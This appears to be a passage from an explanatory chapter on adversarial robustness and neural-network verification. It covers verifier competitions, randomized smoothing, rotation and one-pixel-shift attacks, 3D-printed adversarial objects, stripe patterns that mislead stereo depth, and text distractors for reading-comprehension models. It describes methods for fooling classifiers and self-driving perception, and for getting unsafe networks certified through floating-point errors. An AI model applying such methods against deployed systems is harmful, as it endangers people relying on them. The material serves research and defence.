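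Some of the defences already had published attacks, so the models might have seen the solutions in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. They also caution that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that the best version of the defence is broken, since they may have used simplified versions or poor settings.

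These figures describe models from early 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Running an agent against a defence already cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model, so developers could test every new defence this way before publishing it. But if the agent failed, they would still have to find out whether the defence was robust or the agent had been unable to run the code.

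## Proving that no counterexample exists

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Formal verification tries to rule this out. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It searches the region for an input whose output violates the property. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those no attack would have tried. Often it runs out of time before doing either, which leaves the question open.

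For an image classifier, the region is usually every input within the perturbation budget of one test image, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score. A Lipschitz bound can also prove this, but it summarises the whole network in one number. Verifiers analyse the individual units, which takes much more computation but can succeed on networks that were not designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

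### Exact search

ReLU networks suit exact methods because each unit has only two modes. It is active if it passes on a positive value unchanged, and inactive if it outputs zero. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide whether any input consistent with those modes violates the property. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

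*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these combinations by extending the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems. It gives each unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. It lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation, then repairs the violations one at a time.

Take a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose that someone wants to know whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and proceeds roughly as follows:

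1. The output is too small, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The hidden units must now add up to 0.5, so it sets the first unit's value after the ReLU to 0.5.
3. That unit's value before the ReLU is still 0, so it raises this to 0.5 as well.
4. The input must then be 0.5, which makes the second unit's value −0.5 before the ReLU and 0 after it.

Everything is now consistent, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The program never had to consider the two modes of a unit separately. In larger problems, it splits a unit into these two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the resulting constraints determined the modes of all the others.

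They applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". Earlier certification work on such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in other encounters.

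Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, in about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. A related property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice in such situations, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample shows only that the network violates the written property, so someone must still decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

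#### Why some cases must be hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method decides every case quickly, and one that did could also be used to solve a large family of famously hard problems quickly.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can represent the list, with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of such units over all conditions is zero only if every condition holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make this sum zero, but a second output can detect them because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Finding an input that makes both outputs zero is therefore equivalent to solving the 3-SAT problem.

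The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, uses a construction of this kind as a test because the test's designer knows the right answers in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 cases, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so verifiers can still be fast on many particular networks.

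### Bounds that keep track of the input

A cheaper approach is to calculate limits on each unit's value and pass these from layer to layer. How well this works depends on how much the calculation remembers about the input. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) and that the output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5

The true output is always 0.5. The task is to prove that it is positive.

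Interval bound propagation bounds each unit separately. Each ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and y lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are correct, but they do not prove that y is positive. The lower bound could be reached only if the first unit output 0 and the second output 1, which cannot happen because both receive the same x.

Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formulas. For x between −1 and 1,

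αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Using the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x

With α = 0 or α = 1, this can be as low as −0.5, which is no improvement. With α = 0.5, it is zero for every x, so choosing the slope well raises the lower limit from −0.5 to 0. That still does not quite prove that y is positive.

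Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If x ≥ 0, both units output x, so y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. If x ≤ 0, both output zero, and y is again 0.5. Every input falls into at least one of these cases, so y is 0.5 for every input.

The split would not have been enough with plain intervals, which still give limits of −0.5 and 1.5 for x between 0 and 1. A piece of width w in this branch gives limits of 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, so intervals succeed only if x is cut further, into pieces narrower than 0.5. This takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PyRAT, a French verifier, therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLU units on larger networks.

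The general method is branch and bound. The verifier bounds the outputs over the whole region, discards the region if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it and repeats on each part. Many tools run an attack such as PGD first, since a single counterexample ends the search. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, computes the bounds on graphics processors and tightens them with gradient ascent.

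A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Branch and bound on ReLU units can be complete, because no approximation is needed once every unit's mode is fixed. An incomplete verifier may stop with "unknown". Either kind should be sound, meaning it never gives a proof of a false claim.

### Solved and unsolved cases in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a competition with eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 cases, and some also entered an extended track with 245 more cases. The properties concerned image labels, aircraft maintenance, power grids, malware detection and the stability of controllers, among other things.

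α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the regular cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It left 208 undecided and lost points for one wrong answer. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
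| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. The original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have since decided all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case. Researchers at Stony Brook University wrote one of these tools, Vibecheck, in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. It came second overall, solving 3,108 regular cases with no penalties.

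The 94% depends on which cases the competition included, so it doesn't show how often verification works on an ordinary network. Almost a third of the cases come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are tiny, but the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude cases that a simple method could already prove. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the competition, but some of its cases allow only one pixel to change, while the transformers are small and their budget is only 1/255. VGG-16 dates from 2014, so even the largest network in the competition is old and small by current standards.

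#### What undecided cases do to a robustness score

Timeouts make it hard to compare networks. One benchmark uses image classifiers whose developers trained them to be easy to certify. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each image. Three of the results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Network and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved robust | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
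|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |

The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its range contains the other network's range, so nobody can yet tell which is more robust.

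The range at 8/255 is much narrower and far below the 74% robust accuracy of the 2024 network that held up best under AutoAttack. The 74% is an upper bound from attacks on a different network, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that developers still give up a lot of accuracy to get a proof.

### Wrong answers

The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 penalties, of which 955 went to Agate, an early prototype. A late bug made Agate write out its counterexamples incorrectly. NeuralSAT, an established tool that came fourth, had 94 penalties, and nnenum had 58. The totals include penalties for missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many tools claimed a false proof.

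False proofs are also hard to detect. Nobody knows the right answer for most cases, so the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already excluded images on which a long PGD attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining cases may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs could all be correct, but its ten penalties on other benchmarks are a reason to wait for a second tool to confirm them.

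Developers have responded by testing verifiers much as Zimmermann and colleagues tested attacks. SoundnessBench contains 60 cases, some with planted counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that relies on PGD for its counterexamples, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from this benchmark and was enough to put it behind Vibecheck.

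A more thorough remedy is for a verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Users would then have to trust only the checker. Several groups have built verifiers that do this for neural networks, and the organisers would eventually like to require such proofs.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while computers round after nearly every operation. Suppose one layer adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next layer subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so for inputs between 0.6 and 1 a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the first layer's result rounds to exactly 100,000,000 and the output is 0.

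Real networks rarely contain such a step, but smaller errors can matter too. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims about an ordinarily trained network. It also shows how to construct networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Someone could therefore get an unsafe network certified by designing it to exploit the verifier's rounding errors.

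Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. The Reluplex paper acknowledges that these checks increase confidence without guaranteeing soundness, so its results on ACAS Xu are strong evidence but not proofs in the strictest sense.

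A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Jia and Rinard argue that a reliable verifier must also allow for rounding in the network's calculations. The network's rounding is harder to account for because the result can depend on the order in which a particular machine adds the numbers.

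The competition changed its rules in 2026 for this reason. In earlier years, a counterexample could break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be technically correct. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns points but cannot invalidate another tool's proof. The organisers describe this as a compromise, because results in borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

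### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers that track every unit scale poorly to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) avoids this problem by certifying the network's vote over many noisy copies of the image. The method needs only the network's predictions, so the proof works for any number of layers, with or without attention.

The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and returns the label that the network gives most often. Let p be the probability of that label. The simplest version of the guarantee treats all the other labels as a single rival with probability 1 − p. The vote then cannot change as long as the L2 norm of the perturbation is below

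R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the formula of Ford and colleagues. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them enter regions where the network gives another label. For a given p, the winning label loses votes fastest if the boundary is flat and the image moves straight towards it. The boundary is then σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away, and the vote is tied when the image reaches it. With any other boundary, the winning label keeps at least as many votes. Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary, but here this is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for every network. However, it applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before.

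Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it from random samples, and this limits the radius. Suppose that all n noisy copies receive the same label. A label with probability p would produce this result with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% confidence, the evaluator can exclude only those values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, so the lower limit on p is

0.001^(1/n)

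For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that number is about 3.8. Even a unanimous vote therefore certifies a radius of at most 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Taking 10 million samples raises the limit only to about 4.8σ.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p. This trade-off seriously limits certification for the L-infinity budgets that most attacks use. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, which can be certified with σ = 0.5 if p is at least 0.99975. The same change to a 224 by 224 colour photograph has a norm of 12.2. Certifying that with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

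The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, an evaluator who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten overstated radii. Unlike the risk of a software bug, this risk has a known limit, which the evaluator can lower by requiring a higher confidence level. The extra computation is harder to avoid, because a deployed system has to process many noisy copies of every image it receives.

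### From single images to every input

A certificate covers only the specified region, which can be very small. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, a network must recognise objects indoors while the camera shifts by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. The benchmark records the darkest and brightest value of each pixel during the movement, then allows every combination of values in between. Many of these combinations are pictures that no movement would create, so the six counterexamples may not be views that a camera could produce.

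Proving that a classifier is robust around individual images also does not prove that it is robust around every image. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than the usual perturbation budget, so a certificate for a dog picture does not cover any cat picture in the dataset. Even certifying all 10,000 test images leaves most new pictures uncovered. Certified accuracy only estimates how often certification would succeed on other images from the same source.

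A defender can reply that the system can check each image when it arrives, so nobody has to certify future images in advance. This works even if an attacker has already altered the image. Suppose the system receives x′ and proves that every input within ε of x′ gets the label "cat". If the attacker changed the original image x by at most ε, then x is one of those inputs, so the network would have labeled it "cat" too. The attack therefore hasn't changed the label, which is wrong only if the network would also have mislabeled x.

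The check cannot succeed for every image. A classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between them, and the region that can be certified around an image next to the boundary is too small to be useful. The system must be able to decline to answer there, and an attacker who only wants to stop it from working can push images into that area. A Lipschitz bound adds almost no computation to classifying an image, but a verifier that needs several minutes per image is too slow for a moving car. Checking each image also does not help with the digits of Tramèr and colleagues, where the certified label stayed the same although the correct one had changed.

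Researchers can sometimes check a property across a wide range of inputs instead of only near selected examples. The safety certificates in another 2026 benchmark are small networks that should guarantee that a controlled system stays in a safe state once it is in one. The verifier has to check this for every state within fixed limits. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and three tools decided all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. The ACAS Xu properties also cover large ranges of positions and speeds.

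Such proofs are possible because engineers can state the requirement as a formula, including what it means for an aircraft to be directly ahead. But nobody has yet found a formula for the set of all pictures that show a cat, so verifiers can only check an image classifier against the labels that people have given to particular pictures.

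## Counterexamples that are not small pixel changes

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many of its pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the usual attacks and certificates don't cover it. People still recognize the object, and most would expect a network to recognize it too, but resistance to faint noise doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers have therefore built tests from other kinds of change, including rotated pictures, patterned objects, unusual photographs and misleading sentences.

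### Shifts and rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

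(u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu, u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv)

With so few numbers, the researchers could simply try a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 versions of each image. They compared this with 200 steps of gradient ascent on the three numbers, and with taking the worst of ten random choices. The accuracy of networks with ordinary training was:

| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten random changes | Gradient search | Grid search |
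|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search over rotations and shifts did no better than a single random change, and ten random tries did far better than either. With pixel changes, by contrast, PGD works well and random noise causes very few errors. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift and found many separate peaks, a lot of them low, where a gradient search gets stuck. A tester who relied on gradients would have reported 62.7% accuracy for a network whose accuracy on the worst rotations and shifts was at most 2.8%.

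Rotating a picture can push its corners out of the frame, but this missing content does not fully explain the networks' failures. When the researchers trained and tested networks on images surrounded by a black border, which kept the whole picture visible, the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% for the ordinary network to 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 6.0%. Combining rotations and shifts with pixel perturbations reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate losses, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit largely separate weaknesses.

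Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised it to 69.2% and 52.8%. Adding a vote over the network's predictions for several random versions of each test image gave the best results, 82% and 56%.

#### A shift of one pixel

A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so these results don't test the premise about invisible changes. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved pictures by one pixel, a change nobody notices, without searching for a direction that would fool the network. In most of their tests with normally cropped ImageNet photographs, the network's top label changed for 5% to 14% of the images. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels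 and placed them on a black background, the figure reached almost 30%. These figures include changes from one wrong label to another, so they are not error rates.

Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so designers expected that shifting an image would not affect the output. But most of these networks also discard values between layers, for example by keeping every second one. Suppose a filter's response to an image is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and shifting the image by one pixel changes it to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the network keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh values, it loses the 1 for the original image but keeps it for the shifted one.

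Blurring the values first does not fully solve this, because later steps in the network can undo the benefit. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, the blurred and thinned-out lists are (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. If the next step passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Networks have many such steps, and in the tests on small embedded pictures, networks with added blurring still changed their answer about 15% of the time.

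Training on randomly positioned crops of every image also protected the networks from shifts less than expected, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. A network can do well in training if it ignores shifts only in pictures like these, and the networks had learned to do roughly that. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the label of the least typical photographs almost 30% of the time. A small CIFAR-10 network that discarded no values was completely unaffected by shifts, but this design takes too much computation for large images.

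### Objects that fool a camera from many angles

An adversarial image often stops working when someone prints it and photographs it from an angle, because the camera records different pixel values. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got around this by including the changes of viewpoint in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the x′ that maximises

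average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or camera noise. The distance d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the transformation, and λ sets the weight given to this distance. At each step, the program samples some transformations, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average. Attacks on randomised defences use the same kind of averaging.

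A small example shows why one viewpoint is not enough. Suppose an attacker can change two patches of an object's surface by amounts a and b, and that the wrong label wins when its lead is positive:

- From the front, the lead is 4a − 2b − 0.15.
- From the side, the lead is −2a + 4b − 0.15.

If each patch can change by up to 0.1, the best attack from the front is a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. This gives a lead of 0.45 from the front but −0.75 from the side. Maximizing the average lead across the two views instead gives a = b = 0.1 and a lead of 0.05 from both. Fooling both views takes changes of more than 0.075, while fooling the front view alone takes just over 0.025. Athalye and colleagues likewise report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

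For a solid object, x is the surface pattern, and t draws the object from a random angle and distance. The researchers optimised patterns for ten digital models with 20 target labels each. On average, an ImageNet classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random views. They then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each:

| Object | Label chosen by the attacker | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
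|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The researchers could not model the printer, lighting and camera exactly, so these results show that an attack can work with only an approximate range of transformations. But the researchers had full access to the classifier, a standard network of the time, and they printed only two adversarial objects.

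### Stripes that mislead depth estimates

Some patterns can mislead a machine even if nobody optimises them against a network. Many robots, drones and cars judge distance with two cameras side by side. A program matches each point in the left picture to the same point in the right one, and the closer the object is, the larger the shift between them. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the estimated shift at a point x as

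d*(x) = the d that minimises C(x, d)

where C(x, d) measures how badly the point at x in the left picture matches the one at x − d in the right. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then C(x, d + s) is about the same as C(x, d), so the program has several equally good matches. Suppose that stripes on a wall 10 metres away repeat every 20 pixels and the true shift is 30. A shift of 50 fits just as well and would put the wall at 6 metres, while a shift of 10 would put it at 30 metres.

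The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes tests of this weakness on real equipment. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of it was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same problem in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the error can also happen without an attacker, for instance near a fence with regular stripes.

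The announcement states that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but it gives no error rates. In *DepthVanish*, repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect: the estimated distance was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The researchers therefore looked for more structured patches. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports an optimised texture that misled depth estimates on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform. The texture had little effect unless the optimisation kept the two cameras' views consistent, and it transferred less well to networks that refine their estimates repeatedly. Repetition can therefore cause errors, but whether it does depends on the pattern, its size and the system.

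The Florida team's remedy also differs from adversarial training. They gave conventional algorithms an extra step that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also changed how the AI models respond to these patterns, rather than showing them more examples. This approach makes sense when the ambiguity comes from the matching problem itself.

### Coverage borrowed from software testing

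Somebody had to think of trying rotations, printed turtles and stripes, and other changes may go untested because nobody thinks of them. Software engineers partly address this problem by measuring statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs, and writing more tests for the remaining lines. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied this kind of search to neural networks, but points out that the usual coverage measures don't transfer directly. A network usually performs the same calculations on every image, so a single image would cover almost all of the code.

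*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task. It uses gradients to alter an input so that the networks disagree and neurons that no earlier test activated become active. Disagreement reveals an error without a human label, since at least one network must be wrong if the input has a single right answer. Users can restrict the search to realistic changes, such as different lighting or a partly covered lens. Retraining on these inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

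Higher test coverage doesn't necessarily make a network less likely to contain undetected faults, although Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that it seems to, because the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour. Coverage can miss faults because neurons act in combination. Suppose one neuron responds to fur and another to wheels, and the network fails only on pictures containing both. Testing it on one picture of a cat and another of a car would activate both neurons, giving 100% coverage, but wouldn't reveal the fault.

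DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than an equal number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than an equal number of adversarial ones. Random and adversarial inputs therefore had almost the same coverage, although adversarial inputs cause errors far more often. This suggests that neuron coverage may be a poor measure of how well a set of inputs exposes errors.

Later measures are finer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs that fall outside this range. Both still measure each neuron separately. One study found limited correlation between coverage and robustness (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019), and *Excitement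 Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites further doubts about whether increasing neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests.

The disagreements that such a search finds are worth investigating whatever the coverage. But the search will miss any error that all the networks share, and the success of transfer attacks suggests that there are many such errors.

### Photographs that a network gets wrong

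A tester can also leave the pictures alone and collect those that already cause mistakes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test called ImageNet-A in this way:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be egregious, leaving out rare and overlapping ones.
2. They downloaded pictures of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, using the labels that users had given them.
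3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%, they deleted the picture.
4. They kept at most 15 pictures for any one confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx.
5. Graduate students selected clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" presents a test of 7,500 pictures. For dragonflies, the selection started with 81,413 pictures. Filtering with neural networks left 8,925, and limiting how often the same confusion could recur left 1,452. Students chose 80 of those.

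A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, although classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The researchers who built ImageNet-A estimate that their graduate students would score about 90% on it, so most of the pictures have a recognisable subject. Classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

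The 2.2% score mainly measures how much a network's mistakes overlap with those of the networks used for filtering. The filter had already removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures because a ResNet-50 did too well on them, so the score does not mean that the network fails on 98% of unusual photographs.

Suppose two networks each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs and have 50 of these mistakes in common. Both are 90% accurate. On a test made only from the first network's mistakes, the first network scores 0% and the second scores 50%. A test made only from the second network's mistakes reverses the scores.

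On ImageNet-A, other networks of that period shared many of ResNet-50's mistakes. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design, scored about 2%, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%, still far below the human estimate. These scores can't show how much of DeiT's lead comes from making fewer mistakes overall and how much from making different mistakes from ResNet-50's. All these networks date from about 2021 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to current vision models.

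ImageNet-A also shows how little one kind of robustness may help with another. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 1.7%, slightly lower than one trained normally. Training on pictures with the textures of paintings greatly improves performance on artificially corrupted images, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled pictures helped more, raising accuracy to 11.4%.

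### Tests made of text

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so even a small edit to a text may change the right answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) left the original text unchanged and added a sentence to the end. It used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly until the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It then answered "Jeff Dean".

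They made most of these sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes important words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a false answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
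4. Five people correct the grammar, and three others remove sentences that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

The attack then tries each remaining sentence on the system and keeps the one that causes the worst answer. This lowered the average F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 75.4 to 36.4 across 16 published systems. In another version, a program searched for ten words that would mislead the system, even if they made no sense. The average F1 score for four systems fell to 6.7.

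People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the attack was scored by the worst result from up to five versions of each question, and people make occasional slips on any version. With a single added sentence chosen at random, they scored 89.2. The same random sentences reduced the average for the four systems from 75.7 to about 43, so most of the systems' drop did not depend on tailoring the sentence to the system.

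Jia and Liang call this failure overstability, in contrast to the oversensitivity that pixel attacks exploit. The systems treated a sentence about a different person and game as if it answered the question, because it shared many words with the question. This resembles the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in networks that classify handwritten digits.

Scores on the ordinary test have since risen a great deal. Bowman and Dahl report in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that the best systems had long since overtaken people on SQuAD 2, a later version of the test. Those scores alone don't show whether the systems had also learned to ignore distracting sentences.

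#### Testing for one shortcut

A distracting sentence shows that something is wrong, but a tester may want to know exactly what. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were relying on three shortcuts and built a test called HANS, which includes many pairs where the shortcuts fail. Pairs like these illustrate the idea:

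| Shortcut: answer "yes" if the second sentence… | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The judge thanked the lawyer. | The lawyer thanked the judge. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the first | The judge near the lawyer smiled. | The lawyer smiled. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the judge smiled, the lawyer left. | The judge smiled. |

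The correct answer in each row is "no". McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, performed very poorly on HANS. One of them was BERT, a leading language model at the time. Phang, Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT on MNLI's own questions and measured scores of 82.7% and 85.5% (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021).

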